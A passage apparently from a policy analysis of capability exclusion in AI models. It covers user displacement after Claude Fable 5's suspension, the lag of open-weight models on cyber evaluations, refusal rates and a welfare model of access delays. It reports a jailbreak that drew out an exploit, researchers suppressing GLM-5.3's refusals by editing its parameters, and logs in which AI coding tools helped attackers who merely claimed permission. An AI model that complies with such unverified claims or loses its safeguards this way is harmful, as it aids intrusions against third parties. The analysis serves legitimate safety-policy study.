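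Anthropic later relaxed some of the visible restrictions too. Besides loosening the cybersecurity checks for Claude Opus 5, it stopped rerouting that model's biology questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic said it made the biology change because Opus 5 is less dangerous in that field, so the change doesn't prove that biologists had been leaving.

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 for a different reason. To run the new classifiers, Anthropic stored users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flagged a violation. Microsoft used Anthropic's other models under an agreement that nothing would be stored. The company's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, therefore offered the other Claude models but not Fable 5. The storage was a side effect of access restriction. Exclusion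 might have avoided it, because a developer doesn't need to store conversations to detect misuse of a capability that the model lacks.

### The weeks when Fable 5 was offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 to comply with a US Department of Commerce order. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). The law firm Steptoe attributes the order to a jailbreak that had made the model point out flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

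Excluding one capability could drive away more users than the suspension did, even though removing a whole model is much more drastic. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension, according to its statement of 12 June (quoted in Willison 2026). Most customers had also used Fable 5 for three days at most, so they had little time to build anything around it.

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated each developer's share of the tokens customers sent from these data. The table shows these shares for the week before Fable 5's launch, the week of the launch and suspension, and the last full week of the suspension.

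| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

According to the post, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of share after the launch week, and GLM took most of them. Anthropic's share did fall, but it is doubtful that the suspension of its models was the cause. MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks although no government had suspended its models, and DeepSeek, Tencent and Google also lost share. A popular new model takes users from all its competitors, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension began.

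The result also depends on the starting week. Measured from the launch week, Anthropic's share shrank by 15%, while the combined share of all companies except Anthropic and Z.ai shrank by about 5%. If those other companies are a fair comparison, the suspension reduced Anthropic's traffic by roughly a tenth. Measured from the week before the launch, Anthropic's share shrank by 8% and the others' by 6%, so the difference nearly disappears.

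The earlier week is a better guide to whether existing customers left, because the launch week included people who were just trying out the new model. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so by the end of June Anthropic was handling about 23% more tokens than before it released Fable 5. Anthropic may well have lost growth that Fable 5 would have brought, but that is different from losing existing work.

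Daily figures also suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the suspension. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That traffic fell to 42, 36 and 50 billion on the three days after Fable 5 disappeared, two of which were a weekend, and jumped to 231 billion only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced the new model. If customers had looked for a replacement immediately, traffic should have risen sooner.

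Another problem with the weekly table is that it appears to count only GLM-5.2, which makes Z.ai's gain look larger than it was. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 would have had nearly 2% of early June's traffic, so Z.ai's starting share cannot have been zero.

Many people who lost Fable 5 probably went back to another Claude model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter data, found that after one Claude release, the new version mainly replaced other Claude models and took little from competitors. It also found that some successful launches had no obvious effect on demand for rival models, so a new model's growth doesn't measure how many customers its rivals lost.

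OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of AI users. OpenAI, which makes the best-known chatbot, had less than 5% of the traffic. The customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a hospital or a law firm would. But OpenRouter's figures leave out anyone who runs a model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did. The figures also end before Fable 5 returned, so they don't show whether the people who tried GLM-5.2 stayed with it.

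### Price, privacy and new releases

Use of Chinese open-weight models was growing quickly long before the restrictions of June 2026. Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of these models overtook those of American open models in late July 2025. The Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in the fourteen months to January 2026. Much of that gain came from other open models, notably Meta's. Safeguards on closed models cannot explain why users left Meta's models, though Meta's own safeguards may have driven some away.

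American companies' use of Chinese models followed a similar course. According to Quartz (2026), these models handled 4.5% of the companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025, and over 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, four months before Fable 5 existed. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that the share later reached about 60%. Refusals by earlier models could have contributed to the rise. If restrictions were the main cause, one would expect the fastest growth in cybersecurity and biology, but neither set of figures separates those fields from other work.

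Price is a more obvious cause. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. One user told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models came close to American ones on code and research, and were "good enough" at a few cents per million output tokens, compared with 30 to 50 dollars. CNA also cites lower cost as a reason for GLM-5.2's popularity in Silicon Valley. The saving on a whole task can be smaller than these prices suggest, because some models generate more tokens to reach the same answer. *Quantitative Analysis* reports about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

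However, a lower price alone doesn't make people switch. Between May and September 2025, closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats this as evidence of switching costs. For example, users who change provider may lose their conversation history and the personalisation built on it. Open models also had only about 90% of the closed models' performance. If most usage stayed with closed models despite such a large saving, a small loss of capability in one rarely used subject would probably cause very little switching.

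By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, but their absolute usage was still rising. If that share is roughly comparable with the earlier 80%, total traffic must have grown at least 3.5-fold (80 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.5). Most of the new traffic went to other models. Some of it may have been work that would otherwise have gone to the American companies, but the falling share does not mean that users left them in large numbers.

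Use of a new model can grow very quickly even without restrictions on competing models. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that accounted for over a quarter of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January. GLM-5.2 was also strong and low-priced, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its running cost at about half that of its American rivals. On Vercel, a platform for building software, the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew about eightyfold in its first full week. Most of them were presumably writing ordinary software, so the blocked cybersecurity requests are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

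Privacy was a separate reason for Hugging Face, CrowdFense and Microsoft to favor local open-weight models. These models keep data private regardless of which subjects they cover, so developers of closed models would keep losing privacy-sensitive work even if they removed every restriction.

Restrictions matter to some ordinary users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chatbots in late 2025, recruiting mostly through technology forums. Of 170 answers about what frustrated users most, 26 (15.3%) concerned censorship, including refusals and blocked creative writing. Only invented facts drew more complaints (38). Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

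Few of these people had moved because of it, though. Only six respondents had switched from another main chatbot to Grok. Of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, about 20% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. Stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior, and both groups are tiny, but the comparison is consistent with the other evidence that more people switch over price than over content policy.

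The survey also found that 82% of respondents used two or more chatbots. When one model refuses a task, these users can take it to another without closing an account or learning a new product. This makes partial displacement more likely and complete departure less likely. Developers who only count cancelled subscriptions could therefore underestimate displacement.

Some people look for models that don't refuse requests. The security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which people or programs had downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. By comparison, Lambert and Brand counted about 225 million downloads in February 2026 for nine leading developers of open models. Demand for unrestricted models is substantial, but we can't tell from the download count who the users were or whether they had left a closed model.

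### What a sound test would measure

None of these cases includes a comparison showing what the same people would have done without the exclusion or restriction. A sound test would track users from before an exclusion until well after it and compare them with similar users who kept the full model.

Suppose a group of security firms sends 60% of its security tasks to a developer's model. After the developer excludes hacking skills, the figure falls to 40%. It would be natural to blame the exclusion for the whole 20-point fall. But suppose a comparison group that kept the complete model also went from 60% to 52%, because a cheaper rival appeared in the same month. The exclusion then accounts for only 12 points:

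(40 − 60) − (52 − 60) = −12

Without the exclusion, the firms would have sent 52% of their security tasks to the model. The exclusion displaced 12 of those 52 percentage points, or 23% of that work. The estimate would have been 33% if there had been no comparison group.

If the developer compared security firms with law firms, a rival model that was especially good at security would make the exclusion seem to drive away more users than it did. GLM-5.2 could have had this effect in June 2026. The safest method is to choose at random which security firms receive the new version first. The developer would then have to run two versions that differ only in the exclusion, which is expensive if the exclusion happens during pretraining. A cheaper trial could use an unlearning method on a finished model, but it would also measure users' response to that method's side effects.

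The test would also have to record where customers took the work instead. A developer can see that a customer sends fewer requests, but not whether the customer chose an open-weight model, a safer specialised tool or a human expert. A marketplace like OpenRouter can see customers switch between the models it offers, but not to a local model. Customers' own records would be better, since many companies send all their AI requests through one internal system.

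Total market shares can't replace this detail. If 2% of a developer's work is in the excluded field and a quarter of that work moves, its total usage falls by 0.5%. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 4.4 percentage points in the week Fable 5 launched. A 0.5% loss couldn't be seen among changes of that size, even if it included many of the developer's most specialised customers.

The measurements should continue for months, because even a brief restriction could cause lasting displacement if users found a good alternative while it was in force. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which people keep using a model that fitted their needs early on. The same habit could also help a developer keep customers if its model already suited them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that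 companies often keep an older version because they have tested it thoroughly. It recommends tracking groups of users from one version to the next before concluding that they resist change.

Developers could study the effects of changes they have already made. When Anthropic stopped rerouting biology questions with Opus 5, it could have compared the change in biologists' use of its models with the change among economists, whose questions it had rarely rerouted. A large increase among biologists alone would suggest that the restriction had been driving work away. However, the better model might have attracted biologists anyway, and the comparison would measure the response to a restriction rather than to the exclusion of a capability. But it would require no extra training, and Anthropic already has most of the data.

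## What the less restricted alternatives can do

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model because a closed one can't hack gains little if the open-weight model is also bad at hacking. How much harm the attacker can do after switching depends largely on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure it by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with matching scores. The best measurements are for hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

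### The AI Security Institute's comparison

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each possibly the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw, exploiting a website or reverse engineering a program. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus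 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

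AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The new figures may still overstate it slightly, because a determined attacker would try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and AISI made no special effort to do so.

### Why the two tests give different lags

A narrow task tests one skill at a time, while the network attack requires a model to plan, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes over many steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern, with the model doing better on bounded technical tasks than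 on attacks with many stages or open-ended research.

The difference between four and seven months is also smaller than it sounds, because it comes from a single model release. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on one test and Opus 4.6's immediate predecessor on the other, and a lag measured this way can only change by the full interval between releases. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it considers the network result weaker evidence.

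The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reached nearly the same answer using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, across all subjects. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag |
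|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks (UK) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects (US) | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks (UK) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack (UK) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (US) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects (US) | 6 months |

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in skill is. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

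### How quickly the gap closed

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still appeared to be well behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20.

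That month the security company Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude at detecting one common kind of flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media (*More Mythos-like models are coming*) that Mythos's real strength was turning flaws into working exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

Dennison's assessment was out of date within about two months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants governments to worry about unguarded models. However, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI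 model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it lagged by about four months.

A model could match Mythos Preview and still trail the best closed models of the time. Claude Opus 5, from July, had already produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, though Anthropic may have run the test differently. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. In similar but not identical tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12.

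Some of GLM-5.3's results may also depend on software it had already seen. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of its successful runs, GLM-5.3 relied partly on code it remembered, although Irregular had told it not to in a separate test. Remembering the original program makes an inserted flaw easy to spot. Such memory wouldn't help an intruder attack a bank's private software, but it could help with open-source programs, which make up much of the world's software.

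### Tests by security companies in the autumn

Two tests from November 2026 suggest that open-weight models are even closer to closed ones. In one, the Israeli company A Security built web applications containing 14 flaws each and gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. According to Infosecurity Magazine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws (13 of 14) in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% (12 of 14) per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run, one flaw fewer than DeepSeek.

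A Security sells AI-driven security testing and ran the models inside its own system of four agents, so a good result for a cheap model also advertises that system. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and at least two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were no longer their makers' strongest. The models were also given leads, so they didn't have to work out where to look. The test is good evidence that open-weight models can confirm and exploit ordinary flaws in web applications, but it doesn't show that they had caught up with the best closed models.

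The evaluation company Vals AI tested models' hacking ability on simulated corporate networks. In one scenario the model entered a network through a public website, and in the other it broke into one company to reach another. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks on average, while Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. Vals makes its money by comparing models, so it has less reason than a security vendor to favour cheap ones, although a surprising result brings it attention. The figures compare DeepSeek only with OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's or Google's. The models also followed instructions that divided the attack into stages, which probably helped a model that is weak at long plans.

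Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron, another security company, were more reserved in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They asked eight models to find 15 flaws that the maintainers of a real web application had already fixed. The maintainers had published the fixes after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorised them. The open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. Hacktron sells automated security testing and lists OpenAI as a partner. It also has a reason to want open-weight models to succeed, because it worries that restrictions on closed models could interrupt its business.

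Success outside the laboratory depends on more than the model. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai's own software and staff surely contributed. Dennison said that in Semgrep's tests, the largest improvements came from better software around the model, not a better model. A skilled attacker can therefore make up some of the lag by building good tools, but a novice with the same model may not be able to.

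### What the alternatives refuse

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. The comparison of the two models' hacking skills is therefore less certain than the comparison of their refusals.

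CAISI's results were more mixed because it also asked openly malicious questions. GLM-5.2 refused most of those, even when the testers used a known trick to get around its safeguards. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, where the requests look like ordinary technical work. Its safeguards seem to respond to stated malicious intent, which people misusing the model don't need to reveal.

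People who download GLM-5.3 can remove even those safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic's researchers altered the model's parameters to suppress refusals, and it then refused only 6% of harmful requests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

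These refusal rates affect how to interpret the lag, because CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with their external safeguards switched off. A misuser with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, so an open-weight model four months behind may already be more useful to them than a newer closed model that blocks the attack.

### Biology

AISI cautions against applying its lag to anything but hacking, and the evidence on biology is much thinner. SaferAI's result, a few months behind, is the most direct estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, an Epoch AI analysis cited in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, concerns general capability. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 include two science tests that cover biology along with physics and chemistry:

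| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind on exploits but close on science, partly because every model scores near the maximum on GPQA Diamond. The results are also consistent with scientific knowledge spreading faster than hacking skill. Developers of open models can train on the same published papers as everyone else, while hacking skill seems to depend more on expensive training in long programming tasks. If so, open models could lag less in factual knowledge about pathogens than in hacking.

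Neither science test measures whether a model can guide someone through a difficult laboratory procedure, which is different from knowing facts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but its test did not check whether the answers were right.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses more relevant tests. Beam's developers tested it on questions about virology, human pathogens and molecular biology to judge whether it would help someone make biological weapons. A model got credit only if it picked every correct statement and no wrong ones. They compared Beam with a dozen open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and rated its effect on the risk as "Limited". Comparing Beam with other open models can help show how much it adds to what people can already download. But the displacement argument depends on how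 far all of these models trail the best closed ones, which this comparison can't show.

### Lag, price and privacy

In the break-even formula, *c* is the expected harm from a would-be misuser who has moved to the alternative. A lag reduces *c* only for attacks that need the newest skill. Suppose someone with the newest model and no safeguards could do 10 units of harm, of which 4 require a skill that open-weight models lack. Then *c* is 6 during the lag and rises to 10 when open-weight models catch up. The lag offers little protection to a small company with outdated software, because breaking into it may need no new skill. In the tests above, no open-weight model before GLM-5.3 could write a complete exploit for Chrome.

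Low prices raise *c* by letting people try more often. AISI calculated that a full run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If attempts were independent, twelve tries with Kimi K3 would have about a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72), roughly the same as one try with the best closed model.

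Retrying is less effective against real networks than in AISI's simulated one, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first few failed break-ins and block later attempts. Retrying also doesn't help if the model can never complete a necessary step.

Running a model privately also raises *c*, because no developer can interrupt a weeks-long campaign, as it could with a closed model. But the strongest open-weight models don't run on a laptop. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. The version CAISI tested stores each parameter in one byte, so it needs at least six H200 data-centre chips to hold its roughly 750 gigabytes. Criminals can rent such chips or use someone else's hosted copy, but both cost money and involve a company that might keep records. A well-funded group can manage this more easily than a lone novice.

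### What a six-month lag means

Suppose closed models reach a new level of hacking skill every six months, and open-weight models reach the same level six months later. Then suppose all the leading closed developers exclude hacking from their models.

| Date | Level closed models would have reached | Level open-weight models have | Level that exclusion withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 4 | 5 |
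| July | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Following January | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Would-be intruders get level 5 in July instead of January. After July, leaving level 5 out of a closed model protects almost nobody, but leaving out level 6 still protects people. A developer that keeps excluding the newest skill therefore keeps misusers about six months behind where they would be otherwise, for as long as the lag lasts, but doesn't keep any skill from them permanently. The delay is shorter if another closed developer sells the skill with weak safeguards.

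Mythos Preview fits this timeline fairly closely. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and Z.ai released a comparable open-weight model in late August, between four and five months later. Meanwhile, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They could do this because Anthropic had restricted access to the capability. If it had excluded hacking skill from every version of the model, attackers would have waited just as long, but defenders would have had weaker tools during those months.

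Open models might also take longer to catch up if closed developers exclude hacking skills from theirs. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and they couldn't copy exploits from a model that can't write them. This would slow open developers only if they rely on such copying for hacking skill, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much they do.

Open developers could extend the delay much further by excluding the skill themselves. So far, Z.ai has only postponed a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Exclusion would have kept the skill out of the downloaded copies until someone restored it or another open developer caught up, which might have taken a while. In an Anthropic test of taking control of a program,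 GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every one. For a short time, Z.ai's decision alone may have determined whether anyone could download a model with this level of skill.

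## Who is still stopped or slowed by exclusion

Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that its developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. An intelligence agency can get that hardware, but an angry teenager probably can't. So exclusion can reduce harm even when a less restricted alternative exists, because some would-be misusers take much longer than others to get hold of one and some never do. But defenders have to find a substitute too, and if they take longer than attackers, exclusion could hurt them more than it hurts attackers.

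### Waiting for a substitute

In Commey's welfare model, a laboratory has finished a dual-use model and can withhold or release it. While it withholds the model, other groups look for a substitute. They might steal the model, train their own on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years.

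The next step is to add up the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less. Commey's baseline discounts them at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that had the capability from the start would get 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of use. A group that first has to find a substitute gets:

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A group's discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it gains access. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time than defenders if and only if the adversaries' rate is higher. At the baseline rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90.

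| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Discounted time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 27% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 33% |
| Opportunists | near 0 | very long | near 0 | nearly all |

Commey suggests that opportunists, people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have almost no way to get a substitute. Most of the case for exclusion depends on stopping them. Restriction slows defenders more than it slows capable attackers, so it is worthwhile only if the benefits of preventing harm from opportunists and delaying capable attackers together outweigh what defenders lose.

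Commey chose the rates for illustration, and other values reverse the result. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, releasing the model would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. Biology may be closer to this case than to the baseline, because a virologist whose model lacks virology still has colleagues, journals and trained staff, while a lone attacker has none.

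For hacking, the baseline may overstate how long attackers wait. AISI estimated the capability lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. If adversaries waited five months on average, they would find substitutes at a rate of 2.4 a year and lose only 13% of their discounted time to restriction. Commey warns that the gap between two release dates isn't the same as the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute. The model also treats each group's search as independent, although a public release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day.

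### A head start for defenders

One of the policies in Commey's model gives selected defenders the capability early and releases it to everyone later. The head start helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is:

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

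The first bracket is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries when there is no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

Commey considers a hard case in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4) and the head start lasts one year. The defenders have an 11% chance of deploying first. A longer head start would barely help, because even an unlimited one would give them a one-in-nine chance. At the baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), defenders with a one-year head start deploy first about 70% of the time. If adversaries waited five months, as in the hacking example, the chance would be about 51%.

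Commey also ranks four release policies by their total effect on welfare. Under the baseline assumptions, a head start of 1.72 years followed by public release ranks first, and permanently controlled access ranks third. Controlled access ranks first in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey tried. That share rises from 2.5% in the quarter of the range where opportunistic misuse is lowest to 38% in the quarter where it is highest. These percentages are not probabilities, but they show how much the ranking depends on the number of opportunists and the harm they do.

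### What carries over to exclusion

Commey's four policies are ways to release a capability that already exists, so none of them is exclusion. Controlled access comes closest, because most defenders get nothing directly from the withheld model and have to look for a substitute, as they would after an exclusion. The comparison of waiting times therefore also applies to exclusion.

However, exclusion could change the rates themselves. In Commey's model, a group's overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route to a substitute, and several routes depend on the withheld model. Someone who steals a model that never learned to hack, or buys a stolen account for it, gains no hacking skill from it. Suppose these routes contributed 0.30 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95 per year. Exclusion would close them and reduce the rate to 0.65, so the average wait would grow from 1.05 to 1.54 years. If defenders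 had relied only on other developers' models, their rate would stay at 0.70, making them the faster group. The 0.30 is invented, since nobody has measured how attackers divide their efforts.

Excluding a capability from every version of a model also removes the defenders' head start. That is a large loss in hacking, where defenders can repair software within weeks, but it may be a small one in biology. In a July 2026 essay on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence took years, as developing and distributing Covid vaccines did even at emergency speed. In Commey's terms, μ is low in biology, so a head start would probably fail anyway.

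### Casual misusers

Models that don't refuse are easy to find, although Commey describes opportunists as lacking substitutes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. The pace rose from about 89 a month to 338 once the process became largely automatic. People had also repackaged these models 8,164 times in compressed formats. About 41% of all the versions had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Commercial services also host such models, so customers don't need special hardware.

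Most of these models are far weaker than the best ones, though, and the uncensored copies still lack knowledge of any subject that the original developer filtered out. An opportunist who wants crude insults or a simple phishing email has plenty of substitutes, but one who wants a capability that only the largest models have still needs expensive hardware or a host willing to run the model.

Novices may not want AI's help as much as the objection assumes. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas, researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, collected 97,895 discussions from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025 and read 3,203 closely. They report that unskilled members got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already shared, and that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the instruction.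 They also found signs that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm. However, their main sample ends before the strongest open-weight models appeared, and people who use AI successfully may not discuss it on a forum.

These novices can download ready-made hacking scripts instead of using AI. Excluding hacking from a model wouldn't stop those who do, but they would have gained little from the model anyway.

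Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* is less reassuring about novices. It describes an attacker who gave two older closed models vague instructions and let them research targets, write the attack code and collect the data. It argues that everyday hacking no longer needs a frontier model, because something like Qwen 3.6 running on the attacker's own computer could now automate just as much. Risky Biz did not test this, but if it is right, excluding hacking from the newest closed models stops casual attackers only from doing what older models can't.

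### What malicious users do when a model refuses

Evidence about malicious users' choice of model comes almost entirely from refusals and account bans, where the capability is still in the model. Many of these users don't switch, because they can get what they want by persuading the model. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs, recovered by researchers at Cisco Talos, of attackers' conversations with AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. The logs show that attackers usually just told the model they had permission, and it complied. In one case, the attacker abandoned a model that refused and had an uncensored version finish the task. In another, the model objected only after it had built the tools.

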